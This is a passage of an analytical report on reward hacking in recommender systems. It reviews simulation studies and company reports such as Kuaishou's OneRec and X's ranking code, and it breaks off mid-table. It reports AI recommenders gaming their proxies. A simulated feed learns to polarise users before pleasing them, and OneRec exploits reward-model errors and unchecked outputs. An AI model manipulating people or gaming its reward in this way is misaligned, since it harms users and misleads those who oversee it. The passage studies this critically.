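Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender with an explicitly long horizon. They began with a causal diagram in which a recommendation can lead to reward in two ways. It can lead directly to a click, and it can change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. User tampering is the use of the second path. By their definition, a system does this if, in some situation, it recommends something it would not have recommended if its recommendations had no effect on opinions.

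Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance for each of the others. Items from the opposing side gradually raise the user's chance of clicking on their own side's items, up to 75%. They based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

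Suppose, to illustrate why the order of recommendations matters, that each right-wing item raises the chance of a click on later left-wing items by five percentage points. Thirty left-wing items, each with a 40% chance of a click, would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing items, each with a 10% chance, would get 0.7 clicks, and 23 left-wing items shown after them would get 17.25, for a total of about 18. The first right-wing item loses 0.3 clicks immediately and adds 0.05 to every left-wing item after it, so it raises the total only if more than six left-wing items follow. A system that maximizes only the next click would never show a right-wing item, because a left-wing one is always more likely to be clicked immediately.

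The trained recommender followed much the same plan. It showed left-leaning users centrist and left-wing items for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing items until about halfway, despite the low click rate, and left-wing items after that. For right-leaning users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. It showed centrists, whom it could not profitably polarise, what they liked. The same three phases appeared with partisan users it had not encountered in training.

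The programmers wrote the rule that opposing views polarise people, but the system learned by itself to profile users, polarise them and then please them. For artificial users at least, this shows that a system can find a loophole without help from uploaders or staff. A crude alternative, which recommended ten items at random and then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks, collected similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept arriving at manipulation when a safer policy did about as well. It also suggests that a company would lose little by giving up the manipulation. The comparison is imperfect because about three of the ten random items would have come from the opposing side and polarised the user by accident.

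This counts as reward hacking in the broad sense, because the reward wrongly treats a click from a user whom the feed has polarised like any other click. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering rather than reward tampering, because the system never alters how its reward is calculated. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering would not work here, because they require that the system's observations carry no information about what its reward ought to be. A recommender learns from clicks, which reveal users' opinions. Engineers could instead reward it according to a fixed model of the user's original tastes, but it would then serve a user who had independently become interested in politics poorly.

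### Estimating the change before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that before companies release a new recommender, they predict how it would change its users. Engineers would first train a model to predict how preferences develop, using records of what users saw and chose. They would then run the new recommender on simulated users drawn from that model, compare the resulting preferences with "safe" ones, and penalise the recommender during training for moving users away from the safe preferences.

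Carroll and colleagues offer two reference points for safety. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is what they call natural shifts, the preferences that the user would develop under a recommender that chose at random. They tested the idea on artificial users whose true preferences they knew. These users adopted tastes that were easier to satisfy, and some tastes made their choices more predictable, which gave the recommender something to gain by changing them. Each column below values the chosen items by a different set of preferences:

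| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system earned the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that would have been worth nothing to them under their original preferences. The next-step system shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented this shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would be unlikely to agree. The penalised system's high scores in the last two columns are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers trained it on those measures.

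On a real platform nobody could look up users' true preferences, so the team repeated the test with a learned model of the users. The model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it scored the unpenalised one too highly. It estimated a total of 7.17 across the three measures for an unpenalised system, when the true total was 3.36. A company that relied on such an estimate could identify the worse of two feeds but still badly underestimate the damage.

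### Simulated societies

Recommenders also influence whom people meet. In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) simulated a simple society whose members cooperate with their neighbours or defect, and tend to copy neighbours who prosper. Someone with a defecting neighbour can ask the recommender for a replacement. Carvalho trained some recommenders to maximise the number of requests, which stood for engagement, and others to maximise the final number of cooperators, which stood for the good of society.

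Maximising engagement conflicts with promoting cooperation because satisfied members stop asking for recommendations. Recommending cooperators spreads cooperation and reduces requests, while recommending defectors keeps people coming back to look for someone better. Engagement was a poor proxy for cooperation, and the recommenders that maximised it usually left few cooperators. In societies of 30 members, however, the best of them left about half the population cooperating.

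Competition between recommenders generally helped. In societies of 1,000 members, Carvalho gave 10% an aligned recommender and the rest an engagement maximiser. The engagement maximiser's share fell from 90% to 44% on average, and 47% of members ended up cooperating, compared with 6% when the engagement maximiser had no rival. These runs used simple rules instead of trained systems, and a rule that suggested members at random stood in for the engagement maximiser. Members could also see how well their neighbours were doing and copy their choice of recommender, which is much harder for users of real feeds.

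In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) asked how much of the trouble with social media requires a sophisticated algorithm. They used a language model to simulate 500 users, each with a background drawn from an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow one another over 10,000 steps. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from other accounts. The simulated platform chose these posts without predicting what each user would like.

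The users still separated by party. About 92% of ties stayed within a party, which gave the network an average score of −0.84 on a scale from −1 (all ties within groups) to 1 (all ties between groups). Attention was also very unequal, with 10% of posts receiving 90% of reposts. More partisan users tended to have slightly more followers (correlation 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems may come from the way reposts build networks, and that recommendation algorithms need not be the main cause. Partisan separation appeared without personalised ranking, which counts against blaming that ranking alone. But popularity still determined five of the ten posts each user saw. When they showed those five posts in chronological order instead, the most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. Partisan separation did not fall, and the link between partisanship and influence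 became stronger. In this simulation, ranking by popularity explained much of the inequality in followers but little of the separation. The study measured who followed and reposted whom, so it cannot show whether a feed changes anyone's opinions.

### Language models as test users

Researchers now commonly simulate users with language models. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated film viewers saw recommendations for only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages of these, they tended to rate such films higher and very different genres lower. This resembles the exposure effect that psychologists find in people, but a language model may reproduce it because its training data describes human habits, or for reasons unrelated to those habits.

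The instructions that researchers give these users can also determine the outcome in advance. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) tests whether newer recommenders narrow what people see. Its prompt tells each simulated user to pick only items that truly match its tastes and to act consistently with its persona. This leaves little room for the impulsive choices in the two-selves model or for a change of taste. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) acknowledges a similar risk in its recommender, which favours posts that match a user's interests and could itself create echo chambers. The study therefore varies the recommender's settings to see whether the results hold. It also asks the simulated users for their views in private, because what they post may differ from what they believe.

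Other work has tried to make such results easier to check. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) rebuilt an earlier echo-chamber simulation from separate parts and reproduced its main pattern. Researchers can then change only what users see, for instance by replacing agreeable posts with opposing or random ones.

The best way to check simulated users is to compare them with people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose research team includes Meta staff, exposed 13,835 simulated users to real posts from X. Moving verified news to prominent positions raised engagement with news more than adding news or attaching celebrity cues did. The team compared the effect of adding news with results from a similar human study, and both effects were in the same direction. It did not make that comparison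 for the change in ranking, which had the largest effect. The simulation also ran for only 20 steps and measured engagement, so its agreement with the human study is weak evidence that simulated users change their tastes as people do over months.

All these studies depend on such assumptions about how people change. Krueger and colleagues assumed that seeing an article increases interest in its topic, while Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing the other side's articles increases attachment to one's own. If opposing views moderated people instead, the same training would have given the recommender no incentive to polarise anyone. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that modelling choices strongly affect results, and that even large experiments on recommenders have reached opposite conclusions.

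### Manipulation or a new taste?

Even a perfect model of how people change would not show which changes are wrong. The numbers in Bob's case would also fit someone who dislikes opera, sits through one, and loves opera from then on. Calling the system's behavior reward hacking assumes that it failed to pursue a true objective, but that objective would differ depending on whether it was based on Bob's preferences before or after the change.

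Carroll, Chan and colleagues found no agreed definition of manipulation and no reliable way to measure it. Definitions differ on whether the system must have an incentive to change people, act on that incentive systematically, influence them covertly or cause harm. If all deliberate influence counted as manipulation, so would software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which could mean with a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or none at all. People might also have become more partisan without the recommender, and a "natural" baseline would treat that drift as safe.

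In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences a system should serve, and found faults in all of them. Judging by a user's initial preferences can lock people into views they would have outgrown, while using their final preferences permits any change that leaves them satisfied. A stricter rule allows an action only if every version of the user would prefer it to inaction, but in cases like Bob's this leaves inaction as the only option.

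A more practical proposal from Carroll, Chan and colleagues is to ask users directly. Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. Platforms could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Because people give this second answer after they have changed, it is more informative alongside the first. Carroll and colleagues add that a platform may have a direct conflict of interest with users who want to spend less time on it.

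## Reward hacking in engineers' reports from live systems

Simulations cannot show whether real platforms exploit their proxies, and the engineers who run those platforms are best placed to notice. YouTube's engineers dealt with a failing proxy in 2012, when the company stopped favouring whatever videos attracted clicks and announced the change to creators in *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (YouTube, 2012). YouTube later gave the example of a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match, who under the old system might click on several promising thumbnails and find only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. When YouTube added watch time to the ranking, views immediately dropped by 20%.

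YouTube took a rise in total viewing time as a sign that viewers were happier, so it was judging its new proxy, watch time, by watch time itself. Meanwhile, some creators shortened their videos to raise the share that viewers finished, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube later conceded that not all watch time is equal, giving the example of staying up late to watch random videos, and added satisfaction surveys to its signals.

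### How OneRec generates a feed

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has published a much more detailed account of a proxy and its flaws. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), by Guorui Zhou, Jiaxin Deng and colleagues, describes a single model used in place of the usual series of filters and ranking models. By the time of the report, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's two main feeds, which have 400 million daily users.

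OneRec generates a video's identifier one code at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. To create the identifiers, software condenses each video's caption, speech, cover image and five of its frames into lists of numbers, adjusted so that videos with similar audiences have similar lists. A clustering program sorts the videos into thousands of groups, and a video's group number becomes its first code. The program subtracts the group's centre from the video's numbers, sorts what remains into new groups to get the second code, and repeats this for the third. The codes run from coarse to fine, so the first might correspond to cooking, the second to baking and the third to sourdough.

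In one of the sizes the engineers tested, each step has 8,192 groups, which gives 8,192³, or about 550 billion, possible identifiers. Kuaishou has billions of videos, so most possible identifiers belong to no video.

Training begins with records of what people watched. OneRec learns to predict the codes of the next video, which mostly teaches it to copy the older system that chose those videos. The engineers use reinforcement learning to get beyond this. For a random 1% of users, OneRec generates 512 videos each, and a separate reward model scores every one. The training program then compares each score with the others for the same user:

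Advantage = (video's score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

A positive advantage makes OneRec more likely to recommend the video, and a negative one makes it less likely. If four videos score 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.3, and the advantages are about −0.58 for each of the first three and +1.73 for the fourth.

Nobody watches these practice videos, and the reward model only predicts how the user would react to them. Kuaishou trains it on past clicks, long views, likes and other responses. If the model consistently overrates some kind of video, training will push OneRec towards that kind.

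### Predicted viewing as the reward

Kuaishou's usual reward blends many responses. To see the effect of reinforcement learning more clearly, the engineers first ran live tests with a single reward, the predicted probability that the user would view the video. They also varied how many candidates OneRec generated for each request. The last three columns below compare OneRec with Kuaishou's existing system. App time is the total time people spent in the app.

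| Candidates | Reinforcement learning | Predicted viewing | Watch time | App time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | 0.1978 | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
| 32 | Yes | 0.2138 | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
| 128 | No | 0.2239 | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
| 128 | Yes | 0.2387 | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | No | 0.2444 | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
| 512 | Yes | 0.2494 | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

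With 32 candidates, reinforcement learning nearly doubled the gain in watch time and more than doubled the loss in videos viewed. Dividing watch time by views shows that, compared with the old system, people spent about 6% longer on each video before this training and about 14% longer after it.

Some of the relative changes in the report do not match its own figures. It gives the effect of reinforcement learning on views at 32 candidates as −3.69%, but a move from −4.18% to −9.87% is a fall of 5.94%. At 128 candidates, it gives the effect on watch time as +1.53%, but its figures imply +0.58%.

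A fall in views does not prove harm. YouTube's views fell by a fifth when it stopped rewarding misleading thumbnails, and people may watch fewer videos because they have found some worth finishing. Kuaishou's engineers warned that longer viewing does not necessarily indicate good recommendations when views fall by so much, but they still chose their training settings by watch time and app time and treated views as a reference figure.

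Generating more candidates had the same effect as reinforcement learning, but larger. Without any reinforcement learning, going from 32 candidates to 512 increased the gain in watch time from 1.62% to 6.32% and the loss of views from 4.18% to 15.54%. This is probably because OneRec can use the reward model to select among its candidates, and picking the best of 512 by a proxy optimises that proxy more strongly than picking the best of 32. A safeguard that applied only to training would miss this effect because it arises when the system generates recommendations.

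With 512 candidates, the effect of reinforcement learning reversed. It shrank the gain in watch time from 6.32% to 5.88% and the loss of views from 15.54% to 13.88%. Reinforcement learning still raised predicted viewing by 2.05%, but it lowered actual watch time by 0.41%. This comparison comes closest of any in these tests to the formal definition of a hackable proxy, in which one measure rises as the other falls. The engineers do not call it reward hacking, and they give no margin of error for the comparison. App time rose by 0.09%, just under the 0.1% that Kuaishou counts as statistically significant.

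### What the engineers called reward hacking

The engineers used the term "reward hacking" for a different comparison, between practice videos generated by a fixed copy of the original model and those generated by the latest version of the model in training. Using the latest version, called on-policy training, lets OneRec learn from its most recent choices. It raised predicted viewing by 5.61%, from 0.2262 to 0.2389, but app time by only about 0.04 percentage points. Watch time rose by about 0.8%. Views fell by 0.44%, although the report prints −13.89%, apparently by repeating the figure from the row above. The engineers blamed the disappointing result on a poorly defined reward, "leading to slight reward hacking".

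Their diagnosis is plausible, because a model that learns from its own output has more chances to find videos that the reward model overrates. But other explanations fit the same numbers. People have limited free time, so the total time they spend in the app might rise little even if the predictions of more viewing were perfectly accurate. The difference in app time is also too small to be significant by Kuaishou's own standard. A better test would compare predicted with actual viewing for the same videos before and after training. If the gap grew, OneRec would have learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

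"Slight" is a fair description in any case. Under the looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, hacking leaves the true objective lower than it was under the baseline, but here app time stayed above the old system's level throughout. The engineers also treated app time as the true objective, so the gap they found was between predicted and actual engagement, not between engagement and users' well-being.

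The engineers then went back to the blended reward. On the main app, training with it raised watch time by 0.21%, app time by 0.26% and views by 0.17%, compared with OneRec without it. They concluded that the overall experience had improved. The broader proxy avoided the loss of views, but the engineers still measured only engagement in this comparison.

### Failures that staff could check

Two other failures are easier to establish. The first is that, after reinforcement learning, fewer than half of the identifiers OneRec generated belonged to real videos. The engineers attribute this to what other researchers call a squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of a poor recommendation, most of that probability moves to the output that was already most likely. Other valid identifiers can then become as improbable as invalid ones, and the model can no longer distinguish the two.

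The engineers added a format reward, which gives a generated identifier an advantage of 1 if it belongs to a real video and ignores it otherwise. They tried two ways of choosing which identifiers to check:

- **The five most probable out of 128.** These soon became 100% valid, but validity across all 128 rose for a while and then fell.
- **Five at random out of 128.** Validity across the whole set climbed to 95% and stayed there.

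The first version is a small but clear case of specification gaming, since OneRec improved only on the outputs the reward covered. Random checks removed the loophole. The format reward also raised app time by 0.13% and watch time by 0.30%.

The other failure involved viral content farms, which are accounts that mainly post recycled and re-cut clips of uneven quality. Unless Kuaishou filtered the results afterwards, OneRec showed many more of these clips. The engineers set a maximum share for them and, whenever the share exceeded it, multiplied the reward for each such clip by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.8, a farm's clip with a score of 0.6 would count as 0.48 and lose to an original video with 0.5. The penalty cut the exposure of viral content by 9.59%, while watch time and app time remained stable.

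Human oversight worked in this case. Staff noticed a side effect, judged it to be bad and corrected it. But this was possible only because they already had a way to label content farms. A clip that leaves some viewers anxious has no such label, so no penalty would apply to it. Watch time also held steady after the correction, so the test does not show how much viewing Kuaishou would have given up to get rid of the farms.

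### Rewards from real viewing

The team's next version dealt with the reward model itself. In the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the engineers write that rewards based on user feedback can avoid reward hacking, though elsewhere they say only that such rewards reduce the risk. Their main feedback signal is playing time. Longer videos naturally get more of it, so they compare each video with others of similar length in the same user's history:

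Score = share of the user's earlier videos of similar length that they played for no longer than this one

If someone plays a one-minute video for 40 seconds, and they played nine of their last ten videos of about that length for 40 seconds or less, the video scores 0.9. Training then rewards roughly the top-scoring quarter of videos in each batch, penalises any the user marked as disliked, and ignores the rest.

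This prevents OneRec from being rewarded when a reward model wrongly predicts that someone will watch, because the person has to actually watch. But playing time still differs from value. Someone who watches a video of a quarrel to the end at two in the morning, and wishes they hadn't, gives it a high score. In terms of the two-selves model, the records don't distinguish viewing that the user wants from viewing sustained only by impulse. The scoring is also relative, so about a quarter of each batch counts as good even if users regret all of it. The dislike button offers some protection, but it has the same weakness as Twitter's "See less often" button.

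The engineers also compared the two kinds of reward directly. These are the changes on the main Kuaishou app, relative to the first OneRec:

| Outcome | Reward model | User feedback |
|---|---|---|
| App time | +0.27% | +0.30% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% |
| Likes | +6.55% | +2.44% |
| Comments | +15.47% | +0.94% |
| Forwards | +12.02% | +0.80% |

The reward model, which blends many responses, produced more interaction, while the feedback reward, which depends mainly on playing time, produced slightly more time in the app. The engineers concluded that different rewards lead to different preferences in the model. The table does not show which feed users would choose on reflection.

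Some of these effects are also unstable. The report describes the user-feedback version as the same set-up that it tested in an earlier experiment. Comments rose by 6.39% and forwards by 3.43% in the earlier experiment, compared with 0.94% and 0.80% in the later one.

That earlier experiment also tested training OneRec on its own recommendations. When the engineers trained it only on videos the old system had chosen, views fell by 0.90% and comments by 4.98%. When they added videos OneRec had chosen, views rose by 0.72% and comments by 6.39%. They describe this as self-improvement, but it is also a feedback loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues simulated, in which a system's output becomes its training data. Engagement figures do not show whether OneRec learned more about people's tastes or people adapted to its recommendations.

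A final test sent every request from 1% of traffic to the new version. On the main app, likes rose by 15% and comments by 29%, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7%. On Kuaishou Lite, a slimmer version of the app, those views fell by 36.7%. Cluster density, which presumably measures how similar the recommended videos are, rose by 11.7% on the main app and 7.9% on Lite. The engineers call these trends concerning. New videos could still be shown in the other 99% of traffic, but if the same happened across the whole platform, new creators would have far fewer chances to be seen.

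*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a partial remedy from Kwai, the company's overseas app. The remedy adds separate generators for watch time, sharing and new videos, each with a fixed quota of candidates. In a seven-day test in Brazil, the measure for new videos rose by 2.09% and usage time by 0.37%. As with the content farms, staff corrected a side effect after finding a way to count it.

### A reward that favours the same items for everyone

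Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, traced a flaw in a learned reward to one part of its scores. They worked offline with Amazon shopping data, so no customer saw the recommendations. They took a small language model that had learned to predict customers' next beauty product from their earlier ones, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The rewards came from a collaborative-filtering model, which scores products from patterns across many customers' histories.

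Accuracy hardly changed. The share of customers whose actual next product appeared in the top ten went from 0.0851 to 0.0843. But the number of different products ranked first across 15,750 customers fell from 1,317 to 837. For sports goods, it fell from 840 to 169. The scoring model could produce much more variety, since it ranked 3,407 different beauty products first when the researchers used it to rank the catalogue directly.

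To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

Score = product's average score across customers + this customer's difference from that average

Suppose a popular shampoo has an average score of 8 and a speciality soap an average of 5. One customer's scores are 8.5 for the shampoo and 7 for the soap. Ranking by raw score puts the shampoo first, even though the soap suits this customer unusually well. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.5 for the shampoo and 2 for the soap, which puts the soap first.

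The team trained separate models on each part, and also tried dividing the difference by how much each product's scores vary. These are the results for beauty products:

| Reward | Accuracy (top ten) | Different products in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.0851 | 1,317 |
| Full score | 0.0843 | 837 |
| Average only | 0.0318 | 32 |
| Difference only | 0.0813 | 1,830 |
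| Difference, adjusted for variation | 0.0818 | 1,915 |
| Random numbers | 0.0849 | 1,313 |

Random rewards left the range of products almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the collapse. The average part of the score contributed to it, although the experiment does not measure how much. Removing that part restored variety. Accuracy fell slightly for beauty products and improved for sports goods. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the general approach of penalizing departures from the starting model, but making that penalty ten times stronger raised the number of different products in first place only from 837 to 847. A simpler reward, based mainly on whether the model named the correct next product, also did well, reaching an accuracy of 0.0876 with 1,659 different products in first place.

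Overall accuracy was stable, but accuracy for customers whose next product was of middling popularity fell by between 9% and 56% across the four set-ups the team tested.

OneRec might have a similar weakness. Its advantage formula compares different videos for the same user, so it does not remove a video's general appeal across users, and clips that almost everyone watches would win many of these comparisons. This could help explain the rise of content farms, but checking it would require splitting Kuaishou's scores in the same way. Variety is also not the same as well-being. A shopper who needs shampoo gains nothing from a more original suggestion, and Li and colleagues say that wider exposure does not establish fairness.

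### Easier steering, similar destinations

More recent company papers make recommenders easier to adjust. A second team that includes Kuaishou engineers, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, describes the trained OneRec models as a "black-box policy" that is slow to redirect when business goals change. Their alternative leaves the generator as it is and adds the reward while the system is choosing each code:

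Adjusted score = log(probability of the code) + reward / β

Staff can change β at any time. Suppose one code has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 0, and another has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1. When β is 1, the scores are −0.51 and −0.20, so the second code ranks higher. When β is 2, the second code's score drops to −0.70, below the first code's −0.51. The company can therefore switch objectives without retraining the generator, which gives its staff faster control. The objectives are clicks, long views, follows and the gifts that viewers send to live-streamers. In a two-week live test, using clicks as the objective raised the click rate by 0.39% and live-stream watch time by 0.69%.

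At Meta, Srinivas, He and colleagues (2026), in *LIGE-GR*, changed how Instagram Reels and Facebook Video choose a batch of about ten videos. The usual formula scores each video separately. The new system predicts how the user will respond to each one given the videos before it, so it can take account of repetition or fatigue, and then searches for the best sequence. Leaving aside adjustments for variety and platform rules, it scores a list as follows:

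List value = sum over positions of (chance that the viewer gets that far) × (value of the video there)

The value of a video is still a weighted sum of predicted likes, follows, shares and watching. Suppose one opening video is worth 1, but only half of viewers continue after it. Another is worth 0.9, and 90% continue. If the next video is worth 1 in either case, the first list scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the second 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The second list scores higher because more people keep watching, even though its opening video is worth less. A departure lowers the score whether the viewer was bored or had seen enough and gone to bed, because the formula leaves out what the viewer would do instead.

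Time spent rose by 1.14% on Reels and 0.72% on Facebook Video. The design helps oversight because engineers can switch off the additions and return to the earlier system. Srinivas and colleagues warn that replacing the earlier system completely may be harder to undo.

A proxy closer to satisfaction than clicks can still be flawed, as YouTube found when it identified a bias in its predictions of satisfaction. In *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people tend to rate familiar content higher, so a model trained on those ratings recommends more of it. They correct for this by dividing each predicted rating by the average prediction for equally familiar videos, much as Li and colleagues remove each product's average. YouTube has launched the correction, and Ren and colleagues report that viewing of unfamiliar videos rose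 while total watch time stayed stable. The size of the effect is uncertain because several of the published confidence intervals do not contain the corresponding estimates.

### Live tests as evidence

Live tests are strong evidence about what they measure, because random assignment rules out most other explanations and the groups are so large that Kuaishou can treat a 0.1% change in app time as significant. But the result depends on the comparison group. When traffic is heavy, Kuaishou saves computing power by showing users leftover results from earlier requests, and OneRec's main test replaced some of these stale results with fresh ones. App time rose by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite. Compared with an extra group that received only fresh results from the old system, the gains were 0.20% and 0.55%, and likes on Kuaishou Lite were 1.71% lower. More than half of the gain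 in app time in the main test therefore probably came from fresher results.

An average improvement can also hide declines among some users. Pinterest tested a reward meant to encourage longer-term engagement, and average results on its home feed improved. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that longer measurement then showed declining retention and engagement among users outside its core group. The change had also drawn activity away from other parts of the service.

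Another difficulty is that the recommender learns from data collected during the test. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that sent users sleep reminders to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and total use by 2.18%. The algorithm learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and then reinforced the habits the reminders were meant to break. The effects lasted for weeks after the reminders stopped, so a company that treated its algorithm as fixed would have misjudged the campaign's impact.

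The choice of outcomes is a more basic problem than any of these. Kuaishou's main tests measured time in the app, watch time, views, likes, follows, comments, saves, forwards and retention. These are all forms of engagement, so agreement among them is not independent evidence that users are better off. Satisfaction surveys could provide some such evidence, but *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) notes that most methods of predicting satisfaction still rely on behaviour.

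The two-selves model shows that such a set of measures could miss a fall in users' welfare. If content became more moreish and welfare fell, a live test could record only longer sessions and no loss of users. Retention is the most informative of the company's measures, because people who get nothing from an app eventually leave it. In the model, however, nobody leaves until their welfare has fallen to zero.

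## What published source code shows and leaves out

Kuaishou's engineers chose which tests of OneRec to describe. Source code gives outsiders another way to learn what a feed rewards, but a company can also choose which parts to publish. X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published any of its ranking code, and its releases since 2023 cover two very different designs.

### Many parts, then one model

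Twitter's first code release, on 31 March 2023, contained dozens of separate programs, many with a purpose an outsider could identify. X's list of them includes SimClusters, which sorts accounts into communities, RealGraph, which predicts how likely one user is to interact with another, and TweepCred, which calculates an account's reputation. These programs supplied hand-built features, which are inputs that engineers chose and defined. A neural network called the heavy ranker used such features to predict each user's responses to a post, and a formula weighted the predictions and added them up. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), University of St. Gallen researchers who audited X's code, cite a companion file that gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. If the author of the original post engaged with that reply, the weight was 150 times that of a like.

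On 20 January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a new public code repository. The repository had about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines, according to Paul, in *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. The system's ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Engineers adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), which accompanied the next release in May, the engineers write that they "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". The model learns instead from the sequence of posts each user has liked, replied to and shared.

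The model now predicts from different information. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, describes the change in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) as a move from counting actual likes and shares to predicting them, but the heavy ranker of 2023 already used predictions.

### One post through the 2026 feed

Suppose an amateur astronomer posts a photograph of a comet, and someone who doesn't follow the astronomer opens X's For You feed. The system fetches the user's recent activity and follow list. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from the accounts on that list. Phoenix, the learned part of the system, searches everyone else's posts with a pair of networks like Instagram's Two Towers. It finds the comet post because the list of numbers representing the post is close to the list representing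 the user.

The system then adds details such as the author's verification status. It discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted. For each remaining post, Phoenix's transformer predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The transformer uses the user's history but not the competing posts, so the comet post gets the same predictions whatever else is available.

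Finally, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. X published its weights on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main ones. This table applies five of them to invented probabilities for the comet:

| Response | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.0500 |
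| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.0400 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.0432 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 |
| Total | | | 0.0734 |

Several rules then adjust the total. The comet post keeps 75% of its score, or 0.055, because the user doesn't follow the astronomer. If another of the astronomer's posts already ranks higher, the comet post keeps 62.5% of that reduced score, or 0.034. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, also describes a boost for newcomers, which may lift the post to around fifteenth place if the astronomer has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. A further step separates posts that resemble each other.

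The system selects 50 posts, checks them against its visibility rules and shows 35, so it has spares if some fail. JOPR counts 26 checks that apply only when the user doesn't follow the author. A false alarm from a spam detector could therefore hide the comet post from this user while the astronomer's followers still see it.

These rules qualify xAI's statement about hand-engineered features. Engineers removed such features from the model's relevance estimates, but people still decide how much newcomers, strangers and repeated authors gain or lose. They also decided that a reply should count for 20 instead of 5 when it would go to an original post by someone who follows the user and is followed back.

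### What outsiders can check

If the published code matches what X runs, it shows what the ranking model optimizes for. The fifteen responses that xAI lists are all things a user does in the app, from liking a post to reporting its author, and none is a later judgment about whether the time was well spent. The August code also gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so two predicted minutes on an upsetting thread add nearly as much to its score as a like predicted with certainty. Only the negative responses, such as "not interested", could offset this.

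Publication has also exposed special treatment of some accounts and posts. The March 2023 code multiplied the scores of accounts with a blue checkmark, which X sells by subscription, by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for users who did not. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned against treating these multipliers as gains in audience. In the hypothetical feed with the wedding photos, doubling the quarrel's score from 0.25 to 0.50 would move it from last place to first, but a post with a score of 0.05 would stay last even after doubling. In the August 2026 code, JOPR found a filter that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazil's electoral law. An outsider watching feeds might notice that such posts were missing but couldn't tell why.

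But published numbers are easy to misread. Many users divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X's engineers added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of people who already have. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes. When a report is exactly a thousand times less likely than a like, as in the comet example, the report term cancels slightly less than half of the like term.

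Publishing the weights also lets people use them to game the feed, but it can help ordinary users. Someone who knows that "not interested" has a large negative weight has a reason to press it.

### What X withheld, and what Musk promised

The three releases of 2026 differ in how much they contain:

| | January | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
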